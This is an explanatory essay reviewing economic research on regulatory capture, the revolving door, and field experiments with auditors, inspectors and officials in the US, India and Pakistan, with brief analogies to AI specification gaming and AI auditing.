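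Officials may go easy on firms that might later hire them. This doesn't require a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that each side can learn what to expect from past behaviour and industry norms. Ordinary anti-corruption measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, then have no deal to uncover.

The other hypothesis is that ambitious officials enforce the rules vigorously to acquire and display expertise, because firms hire former regulators for it. This seems better for the public, but it could distort regulation in another way. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) notes that expertise is worth more when the rules are complicated, so officials who hope to sell it have a reason to prefer complicated rules.

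Officials might do favours for firms that could later hire them, or they might try to impress future employers by displaying skill. A researcher can test these hypotheses by comparing how the same official treats likely employers and everyone else. If officials are trading favours for jobs, they should favour likely employers, do so more often when those firms are hiring, and make worse decisions as a result. If they are displaying skill, they should be tough on everyone, especially if the future employer values enforcement experience. Evidence that officials who leave were tougher than those who stay is not enough to distinguish the hypotheses, because able people may be both tougher and more employable. Both hypotheses can also be true of the same official, who might work hard on nearly all cases but go easy on a likely employer.

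### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) made this comparison in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, using about a million US patent applications. Inventors usually apply through a law firm, and many examiners later join one. The examiner sees the firm's name and address on their correspondence, and the firm sees the examiner's name. Supervisors are supposed to review junior examiners' decisions but usually approve them with little scrutiny.

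Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms, depending on the statistical controls. The average grant rate was 63 per cent. The smallest estimate controls for lasting differences between examiners and between law firms, so it doesn't arise merely because lenient examiners tend to leave or good firms tend to recruit. The patent office also assigns applications more or less at random within specialist units, which prevents examiners from choosing easy cases from firms they like.

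Examiners might still have granted a firm more patents because its applications were excellent, then sought a job there because they had come to admire it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did, assuming that job seekers care about location. Examiners' grant rates for these firms were about 5 points higher than for others. The advantage for eventual employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth, compared with 7.4 in weak years.

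The best evidence against reverse causation uses the location of examiners' universities, which they attended before they examined any patents. Examiners who later left tended to find jobs near their universities, and while still in government they granted more patents to law firms there. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern, so local loyalty is an unlikely explanation.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents. Citations measure an invention's influence rather than whether it deserved a patent, but an examiner has little control over them. But overall, patents granted by examiners who later left for industry received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners may have been better than average but made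 exceptions for prospective employers, which would fit both hypotheses.

Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that this is the patent office's most pressing problem, and the shrinking time examiners get for each application may well matter more. They also warn that banning examiners from joining law firms could discourage talented people from taking the job, or remove a reason to work hard.

### Lawyers and bank supervisors who got tougher

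The evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, points the other way. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The study's measures of toughness were the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

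SEC lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ much from their colleagues. The clearer result was that the toughest lawyers were those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. These lawyers should have been the most lenient if they had been doing favours. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages and a roughly 7 per cent higher chance of charging the chief executive.

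Ability might explain some of this, though deHaan and colleagues tried to control for it using education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. They also found some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers based in Washington, where they had more access to senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

A more serious limitation is that the study covers only cases the SEC has filed. A lawyer could help a future employer more discreetly by never bringing charges, and the SEC doesn't publish data on people it investigates but doesn't charge. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His organisation had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before investigations reached litigation.

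An article in ProMarket reports that SEC lawyers do not move to the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although the work requires similar skills and can be just as lucrative. If employers only wanted skill at winning cases against companies, those firms should be keen to hire them. Defence firms may instead value contacts at the SEC, or knowledge of how it decides which cases to pursue. That knowledge is a real skill, but officials can acquire it without being tough on companies.

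Evidence from bank supervisors gives some further support to the idea that regulators get industry jobs by showing skill. Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American banking regulators. If supervisors get jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for the private sector when their agency is enforcing the rules strictly. But more left in places and years with more severe enforcement orders, and more people joined the regulators too. However, enforcement rises when banks are in trouble, which is also when they most need staff who understand the rules, and the number of departures doesn't show whether banks hired the strict supervisors or the lenient ones. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their test is somewhat naive and can't rule out distortions on a smaller scale.

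These findings conflict less than they seem to. The patent study compares how an examiner treats different firms, while the SEC study mostly compares lawyers with one another. An SEC lawyer who wins a large penalty from a company may impress the law firms that defend such companies without costing them much, because the client pays the penalty. A patent examiner who rejects an application directly disappoints the prospective employer.

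Supervision differs as well. An examiner decides more or less alone, whereas SEC staff work in teams whose output goes through several levels of review. Cox and Thomas (2019) argue in *Revolving Elites* that this leaves ordinary SEC staff little room for favours, and that the senior officials who set the agenda pose the greater risk. A decision to ignore a subject does not go through the same review as a settlement.

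### Officials who turn down a pay rise

All these studies infer that people wanted an industry job from the fact that they later took one. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a way to observe the motive while officials were still in government. For one year after leaving, senior US federal employees may not contact their former agency on official matters or advise foreign entities. The law defines "senior" by basic pay, so officials who stay just below the threshold avoid the restriction.

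Using federal pay records from 2004 to 2021, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that suspiciously many staff at 35 agencies earned just under the pay threshold for the restriction. They estimate that 31 per cent of the staff at those agencies whose pay might have crossed the threshold kept their salaries below it, giving up about $11,000 each. Some turned down promotions. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after that. Clustering also rose by 6 to 10 percentage points at agencies that had to write new rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010. This new work presumably made their staff's knowledge more valuable to industry.

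This is good evidence that many officials care about their prospects outside government. It also complicates the idea that officials want bigger bureaus in order to earn more, because these officials were refusing higher pay.

The evidence that these regulators went easy on industry is weaker. Agencies with clustering had 51 per cent fewer paperwork regulations than others, and the ones they had cost less to comply with. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think this fits capture better than a display of skill, but they emphasise that clustering isn't randomly distributed across agencies. The agencies with clustering include the National Institutes of Health, which mainly funds research, so part of the gap may reflect the agencies' different purposes, even after statistical controls. Less paperwork may also be good for the public.

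Studies of individuals suggest the opposite. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang traced the full careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and industry were associated with more regulation, stricter enforcement and greater complexity. This pattern, including the complexity, is close to what we would expect if regulators were displaying their skill to potential employers.

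Tightening or loosening the restrictions might make little difference. Kalmenovitz and colleagues simulated abolishing them and estimated that leniency would rise by 1.3 per cent and recruitment by 0.1 per cent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, puts the rise in leniency at almost 3 per cent. Both figures depend on the model's explanation of why the clustering agencies regulate less. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research that found such restrictions had little effect on public utility commissioners.

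A complete ban would probably make it harder to recruit and keep good staff. Lucca and colleagues found that the median stay for bank regulators was six years, and that those with advanced degrees already stayed about two years less than others. The share of recruits who stayed at least three years fell from about 88 per cent for those who started in 1988 to 64 per cent for those who started two decades later.

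### Generous decisions that nobody complains about

An official can also favour an industry without hoping for anything in return. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models regulators who want to make the right decision but also to look competent. A firm can threaten to complain loudly, or "squawk", about any decision that hurts it and say nothing about one that favours it.

Suppose a regulator decides 100 cases, half of which deserve a tough decision and half a generous one. The regulator's information is right 70 per cent of the time. By following it, the regulator makes 50 tough decisions and 50 generous ones, and 15 of each are mistakes. Firms publicise the mistaken tough decisions but keep quiet about the mistaken generous ones. If the regulator is generous in every case, mistakes rise from 30 to 50, but the public hears about none of them.

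A regulator that plays safe to avoid embarrassment would seem to improve if judged by its visible mistakes. This closely resembles specification gaming, with embarrassment as the proxy. In Leaver's model, the least able regulators are the most tempted to play safe because their tough decisions are more likely to be wrong. Abler regulators are bolder because a well-judged tough decision helps prove their ability, but they too become more cautious the more they care about their reputation.

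Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. When a company's costs fall, a commission can review its rates and order it to charge less, which the company will resist. Under the model, commissioners with short terms worry more about their reputation, because they will soon need a new job or reappointment, and so they hold fewer reviews. Capture could have the opposite effect if long terms give commissioners and companies time to develop a cosy relationship.

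The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* reports that between 1982 and 1990 the share of companies facing a formal review fell from about 64 to 5 per cent in states that shortened commissioners' terms, and from 57 to 25 per cent in states that kept long terms. The estimated effect of shorter terms, about 26 percentage points, is large but significant only at the 10 per cent level. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* also reports that longer terms went with lower household electricity bills, which suggests that the additional reviews helped customers.

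Newly appointed commissioners may also hold fewer reviews because they are still learning the job. Leaver considers it "fair" to reject capture here, but calls it a "thornier question" whether fear of complaints is the explanation. The Cicero Institute, which sympathises with public choice theory, objects that the test rejects only a narrow version of capture, in which the company rewards the regulator. Large companies have more lawyers and can complain more loudly, so fear of complaints also gives industry influence. These companies may also be the commissioners' future employers, in which case a reputation for competence is partly a reputation with the companies they regulate.

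The distinction still matters in practice because a legislature worried about commissioners' cosy relationships with industry might shorten their terms, which would make them more timid if Leaver is right. A better remedy for timidity would be to expose mistaken generosity, for example by paying a consumer advocate to challenge the cases that the commission chose not to review.

### The same bank under two supervisors

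Regulators are usually hard to compare because they supervise different firms, and a supervisor that seems strict may just have worse banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by studying state-chartered American banks, where state and federal examiners alternate every 12 or 18 months on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition.

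Each inspection ends with a CAMELS rating, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. The name comes from the initials of the rating's six components, such as capital and management. Federal and state examiners are supposed to apply the same scale. If they did, each should account for about half of the downgrades, since a bank's condition is unlikely to depend on whose turn it is to inspect.

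Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades to bank ratings and state examiners made 38 per cent. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. Federal and state ratings differed most on the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when a federal supervisor was in charge. Some began to adjust before the federal examiners arrived, which would tend to narrow the gap in ratings.

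The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state officials, objected to an early version of the study. CSBS (2012) argued that state and federal examiners share information and often agree a rating together, so the study could not attribute the rating to either one. This is true of many inspections, but co-operation should make the ratings more alike, so it does not explain why they rose and fell with the rotation between state and federal examiners.

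The organisation's better objection was that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate, because state examiners may know more about local conditions. The later version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper partly answers this. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to get into serious trouble later, even after allowing for their average past rating. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between federal and state ratings was associated with a 40 per cent increase in that likelihood. But Agarwal and colleagues accept that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero, which makes it hard to say how strict a supervisor should be.

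The rotation shows convincingly that state and federal examiners applied the same rules differently. It can't show why, because the two groups differ in many ways and each rotation switches all of those differences at once. Agarwal and colleagues looked for reasons by comparing states. State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak, and a one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap with federal examiners by about half. State ratings were closer to federal ones in states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners.

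The January 2012 version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper suggested that regulatory capture explained some of the differences between states, but the 2013 version found no support for this. States with more corruption convictions were no more lenient, and states whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter.

These tests of capture are crude. Convictions of officials for corruption are weak evidence of lawful influence on bank examiners. Agarwal and colleagues also use the rate at which examiners move into finance to measure both the revolving door and the quality of a state's staff. If banks mainly hire good examiners, and good examiners are stricter, the states with the most departures could be the strictest overall even if some examiners were doing favours for particular banks. State examiners were also more lenient towards larger banks, which pay them higher fees,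 but this could also be because larger banks are harder to understand and employ more local people.

A concern for local jobs may not be drift, because state and federal regulators may each be serving a different principal faithfully. A state banking department answers to the state's legislature, which might well want it to be patient with banks during a recession, whereas the federal agencies have to consider the national deposit insurance fund. Even so, a state that keeps a weak bank open protects its own jobs while the insurance fund bears much of the loss if the bank fails.

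### What it takes to prove capture

The patent study comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three tests for capture: a public interest, a shift away from it, and industry action behind the shift. The public has an interest in examiners applying the same standard to every applicant, and examiners favoured their future employers instead. But the study contains almost no evidence about what the law firms intended. Some firms advertise that they employ former examiners, so they have a good reason to recruit examiners even if those examiners did them no favours. An examiner could be lenient in the hope of a job that the firm would have offered anyway.

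The bank study has no evidence of industry action, and the public interest is in dispute. In the utility study, companies' complaints could count as industry action, but the data show only how often commissions held reviews, not what the companies threatened. Kalmenovitz and colleagues provide evidence about officials' motives, but do not show that there was a shift away from the public interest or that an industry helped cause one.

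A regulator that consistently favours established firms is not necessarily captured, as Daniel Carpenter argued in a 2004 article, "Protection without Capture". He modelled an agency that approves products, such as the FDA. Approving a dangerous product would damage the agency's reputation, but delay angers the people who want the product. The agency therefore gathers evidence until it is confident enough to approve, which can take longer for some firms than for others even if none of them has improper influence.

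An agency can approve an established company's drugs faster than a newcomer's without having been captured. In a simplified example, an agency approves a drug once it is 95 per cent sure that the drug is safe, which means odds of 19 to 1, and each successful trial triples the odds. An established company's drugs have proved safe 80 per cent of the time, so its new drug starts at 4 to 1 and passes after two trials, at 36 to 1. The agency knows nothing about a newcomer, so the newcomer's drug starts at 1 to 1, reaches 9 to 1 after two trials and needs a third. The newcomer spends 50 per cent more on trials, and someone looking only at approval times might well conclude that the established company had captured the agency.

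Public pressure can have a similar effect. Patients with an untreated disease will campaign hard for the first drug, but much less for the fifth. If the agency responds by approving the first drug at odds of 9 to 1, even an unknown company needs only two trials, and every later company faces a higher barrier. Pressure from patients then protects the early entrant from competitors without the company having to lobby for it.

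How products perform after approval can help distinguish these explanations. If an agency trusts established companies only because of their record, their drugs should be at least as safe as the legal standard requires, but if it is doing them favours, it will approve some that fall short. The citations in the patent study are useful for the same reason, since an examiner who granted more patents to a future employer because its applications were better should not have granted it less influential ones.

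The same check can't separate industry pressure from pressure by patients, because either can lead the agency to accept a riskier drug. To tell them apart, a researcher would need records of who lobbied the agency and how it responded. The remedies also differ, because restricting officials' future jobs might reduce favours to prospective employers but wouldn't help a newcomer whose only disadvantage is that the regulator doesn't know it. That company would benefit more from a cheaper way to prove that its product is safe.

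## Field experiments with inspectors, auditors and officials

State bank examiners are more lenient than federal ones, but they also differ in training, pay and employer, so we can't tell which difference explains the leniency. A randomized experiment avoids this problem. Researchers choose some offices or firms by lottery and change how they work. Because the choice is random, the chosen group and the rest should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the two groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the change must have caused the difference.

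An experiment can show whether people neglect their task because of how their job is set up, and whether a different set-up would bring them back to it. It is less useful for explaining how the neglect began, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

### Auditors who no longer worked for the factory

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

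*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these safeguards did not work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800, but factories paid an average of 24,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never followed up on them.

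The researchers worked with the board to put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, which had previously chosen their own. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These "back-checks" had no stated consequences in 2009, but in 2010 they determined the auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

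Each of these changes would be easy to get around without the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but whose work isn't checked can keep the money and still invent the readings. If factories can still choose their auditors, checks do little to stop auditors from building a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of laboratory tests has good reason to skip them.

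Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, and 73 per cent of their readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. This rules out two innocent explanations for the bunching just below the limit, that factories were cleaning up just enough to comply or that the government had set the limit to suit them, because in either case the true emissions would have bunched there too.

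Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some cheating continued, since 39 per cent of particle readings under the new rules still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

The most useful evidence about motive comes from audit firms that worked under both systems, as 15 of the 34 did in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that reports on plants under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. These auditors knew how to measure pollution and did so when the job rewarded it. That points to gaming rather than to Merton's displacement of goals, because the auditors could change their behavior from one client to the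 next.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the board was much more likely to impose severe penalties for extreme violations, so honest reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk. Plants at up to one and a half times the limit faced a closure warning or loss of electricity in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit.

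The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contribute a lot to the estimated fall, and capping the highest readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The experiment also doesn't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after it had been falling. This suggests that pay mattered, but the bonus started everywhere at once, so this evidence isn't experimental. Assigning auditors and paying them centrally may not be enough on their own, since Chinese cities got around both measures by giving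 their outside air monitors other contracts.

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues know of, the audited party hires the auditor, and they think the conflict of interest exists in all of them. That would include any market where AI developers choose their own auditors. Gujarat's solution may not transfer easily to complicated businesses. An auditor can learn to test a chimney quickly, but may need years to understand a large company's accounts, and random reassignment every year would waste that knowledge.

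### Twice as many inspections for little gain

The board also sends its own inspectors into factories, but it inspected many plants less often than the official minimum. By that measure it was a lax regulator. It may have lacked staff, or inspectors may have been sparing their friends.

The same four economists tested what would happen if the board met the minimum. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, describes the design. A lottery selected 481 of 960 polluting plants for extra inspections. Each selected plant was guaranteed one inspection a year and had a two-thirds chance of another in each of the other three quarters, or about three a year in total. The board's officials had no say in which of the selected plants got the extra visits.

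*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspections more than doubled, but plants only slightly increased their compliance. A 2014 working paper adds that the selected plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to suffer a costly penalty, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. A ministry that judged the board by its inspections and citations would have considered the programme a success.

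The extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times. These inspections found more extreme violators than the random ones did. The board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violators, so an extra visit to a moderately dirty plant gave the owner little reason to change anything.

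Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to the experiment, that an inspection the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also find that the board knew little about which plants were polluting. Both findings can be true if, for example, one plant in ten is an extreme violator and only those plants clean up after a visit. A random inspection would then reach a violator one time in ten. An official who guesses right three times in ten would do three times as well, but seven out of ten visits would still have no effect. Better monitoring would help such an official more than a rule that sends inspectors everywhere equally.

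The threefold figure depends on a model that assumes the board chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as it can, so the model can't be used to prove that the board has this aim. The comparison of what the inspections found is better evidence, because officials who were protecting the worst polluters would probably not have visited them so often. Inspectors looking for bribes might have done so, since the worst polluters have the most to hide. But the board did punish plants. In the year before the audit experiment, about 10 per cent of the plants in it had their electricity or water cut off at least once.

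The board's failure to meet the minimum inspection frequency was poor evidence of slack or drift, because its approach did more to reduce air pollution than following the rule would have. Discretion worked better here because officials had some idea where the pollution was and were willing to act on it. A fixed rule would be safer where officials lack useful information or have been bribed.

### Safety inspections by lottery

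California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, provides more direct evidence of an agency doing what its mandate requires. The effect of its inspections is normally hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit a workplace after an accident. Inspections can then look harmful because such workplaces already have high injury rates, or helpful because injury rates tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

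Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26 per cent. The average claim must therefore have cost less, perhaps because inspections did most to prevent serious injuries. The improvement lasted at least five years.

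Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress why the study used compensation claims instead of employers' mandatory injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries while making the workplace safer. When federal regulators fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for poor logs in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. An agency judged by the logs would therefore be penalized for enforcing the record-keeping law.

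The inspections did no detectable harm to business. Among inspected firms, 4.4 per cent closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 8.4 per cent to a gain of 8.8 per cent. With a sample this small, the study could easily have missed a 5 per cent fall in sales, which would matter a good deal to an owner. The interval for total wages was narrower, from a loss of 2 per cent to a gain of 3 per cent.

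Levine told Congress that only the luck of a coin toss separated the two groups. But the US Department of Labor reviewed the study, classed it as a good non-experimental one and rated its causal evidence "moderate", because the researchers did not have Cal/OSHA's list of eligible workplaces and couldn't identify those that had lost the lottery. They looked for similar uninspected firms instead, and some of these may have won the lottery without getting a visit, because inspectors had some discretion. The department also runs the federal safety regulator, so it had no obvious reason to play down a favourable result. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

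The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with very high injury rates and chose by lottery which to inspect each year. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

That is remarkably close to the California figure, but the researchers' first analysis found a much smaller effect. They had committed to the method in advance, which prevented them from picking the most flattering one afterwards. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that funded the work, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, those OSHA chose had 3 per cent fewer injuries requiring days off work over the year of inspection and the following three. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07),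 and the funder calls it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

Some of the difference between 3 and 9 per cent arises because the figures measure different things. OSHA inspected about 80 per cent of the workplaces it chose, and later inspected 24 per cent of those it had not chosen. The lottery therefore raised the chance of an inspection by only about 56 percentage points. Dividing 3 by 0.56 gives a fall of roughly 5 per cent per inspection. The published estimate also covers a longer period.

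Even the lower estimate reflects well on OSHA. By Arnold Ventures' figures, an inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting employers' spending on safety. The randomized studies don't prove that OSHA pursues safety in everything it does, but an agency that had lost interest in its mandate would be unlikely to get these results from routine inspections.

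### Could OSHA have chosen better?

OSHA could still have prevented more injuries with the same inspectors. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces would improve most after an inspection, and estimate that inspecting those workplaces could have averted up to twice as many injuries. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they put the gain at up to 16,000 injuries averted and nearly $1 billion over the decade they studied.

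OSHA's register relied on past injury rates, which are an imperfect proxy for present danger. A workplace can have many injuries in one year by chance, so choosing the workplaces with the worst records partly selects for bad luck, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Predicting this year's injuries, instead of relying on past ones, would have captured nearly all of the gain.

In principle, an agency that wanted the fewest injuries would inspect the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries, and these are not always the most dangerous ones. Suppose a foundry has 50 injuries a year and a visit would prevent 2 per cent of them, while a warehouse has 20 and a visit would prevent 15 per cent. A visit would then prevent one injury at the foundry and three at the warehouse.

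A serious objection to relying heavily on predicted responsiveness is that it could weaken deterrence. Employers who know that a bad record brings an inspector have a reason to avoid a bad record. If OSHA instead visited those most likely to respond, a stubborn employer could escape inspection by never responding. Johnson and colleagues made their estimates from past inspections, when no employer was reacting to the new method, so the estimates can't include this loss of deterrence or show how many employers would learn to look unresponsive. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries seems better, because it gives up little of the gain and keeps most of the deterrent.

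### When the overseer is the problem

In both Gujarat studies, the auditors and inspectors had information that others lacked and some freedom to act on it. More checking improved the auditors' work, but taking choices away from the inspectors helped very little. An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, directly compared giving officials freedom with giving them financial rewards.

Procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, buy supplies such as paper and printer toner for government offices. The Accountant General's office checks their paperwork before releasing the money. This is supposed to prevent fraud, but it also lets the office delay a purchase for months. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the provincial government on a trial with 600 officers, described in their 2021 article "The Allocation of Authority in Organizations". Some officers got more autonomy,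 including cash they could spend without prior approval and a limit on the documents the auditors could demand. Others could earn bonuses for good purchasing, some got both, and the rest carried on as before.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The officers were buying standard goods, so the researchers could compare the prices of nearly identical items, a much better measure of value for money than most agencies have. Bonuses had little effect on average.

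The results depended on how quickly the overseer approved purchases. Autonomy cut prices most in districts where the Accountant General's office tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. Where the office approved purchases promptly, autonomy did little, but bonuses worked. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment will probably charge more, and an officer with a bonus can't do much about that. Where payment was prompt, the price depended more on the officer's own effort, so rewarding effort made a difference.

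Economic models of agencies usually assume that the overseer wants what the public wants and lacks only information. In Punjab, some overseers were themselves making government more expensive, so more supervision by them would have made things worse. Less supervision would not help everywhere. In Gujarat, for example, auditors given more freedom would have been just as dependent on the factories. A government needs to find out which level of officials departs further from its goal and move authority to the other. That may be hard, since officials at each level will blame the other.

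### Nurses, time stamps and exempt days

Sometimes senior officials approve a reform and then undo it. Government nurses were often absent from village health centres in Udaipur, a district of the Indian state of Rajasthan. "Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse", a 2008 article by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes an attempt to stop this. A local charity, Seva Mandir, recorded attendance at randomly chosen centres with machines that stamped the time and date. The district health administration promised to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days, and to suspend those who did so again.

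At first attendance rose sharply. The nurses could therefore come to work when their pay depended on it, so bad roads and exhaustion did not fully explain their absences. Then the administration began to let them claim more and more "exempt days", when they were supposed to have official duties elsewhere and were not counted as absent. Within a year and a half, nurses at monitored centres were no more likely to be at work than nurses at unmonitored ones.

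The machines continued to record attendance accurately, but the records no longer mattered because the administration decided which absences to excuse. Some of the duties cited as excuses were surely real, since nurses do attend meetings and training, but it is hard to believe that those duties happened to multiply just after absences began to be penalized.

It isn't clear why the administration gave in. Supervisors may have wanted to avoid a fight with their staff, or may never have believed in the scheme. They were under little pressure from patients, many of whom preferred private healers and didn't expect much from the government's centres. Fire-alarm oversight works only if the people who use a service complain, and hardly anyone in Udaipur did.

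Even a well-designed measuring device can't protect a goal that the enforcers don't share. Gujarat's audit scheme avoided this problem partly because the researchers ran much of it themselves, assigning the auditors and raising the money to pay them. If the board had run those parts, it might have behaved like the health administration.

### Why nobody has randomized an agency's goals

The six experiments changed how private auditors were paid, where inspectors went, or how closely nurses and purchasing staff were monitored, but none changed an agency's purpose. The officials who set a regulator's priorities or decide whether to write a rule were not subjects. A country has one environment ministry, so researchers can't randomly assign a new mandate to half of it. They could assign different instructions to its local offices, but the head office would still choose those instructions.

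Agencies also have to agree to take part. Gujarat's regulator invited economists to examine an audit system it already knew was failing, and Punjab's government let researchers weaken its own auditors. An agency that had come to serve an industry would have good reasons to refuse. Experiments therefore probably leave out the agencies that are hardest to reform, which makes reform look easier than it is.

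Short experiments can also miss later failures. If the nurses' experiment had ended after six months, it would have looked like a success. Duflo and colleagues followed Gujarat's auditors for only two years and warn that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Merton's displacement of goals is slow and would barely have begun in that time. The experiments also come from only three countries, and only the ones in California, in Gujarat's factories and at OSHA dealt with enforcing regulations.

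## Statutory records, interviews and case histories

Researchers have to follow an agency's whole mandate over time to find a slow change in its purpose. Some have compared decades of statutes with the rules agencies wrote under them, some have asked officials what guides their work, and others have reconstructed the histories of single agencies. This evidence is less exact than a pollution reading, but only this kind could reveal goal drift itself.

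### Orders from Congress that went unanswered

American agencies can make binding rules only where a statute lets them. A statute that says an agency "shall" issue rules requires it to do so, while "may" leaves the decision to the agency. In *From Legislation to Regulation*, Yackee and Yackee used this distinction to measure how reliably agencies do what Congress tells them. They found 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave new rule-making power to the Department of the Interior, whose agencies oversee public land, wildlife, parks and mining. They then searched for rules that cited those statutes.

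Only 41 per cent of the statutes led to a final rule. The share was 63 per cent for the 72 statutes that contained an order and 36 per cent for the 318 that only gave permission. Lack of time does not fully explain the low share, because the department took a median of 19 months to propose its first rule under a statute, and the search for rules covered the three years after the last statute passed. When Yackee and Yackee counted only statutes passed in 1980 or earlier, which the department had at least ten years to act on, the shares were 67 per cent for orders and 37 per cent for permissions.

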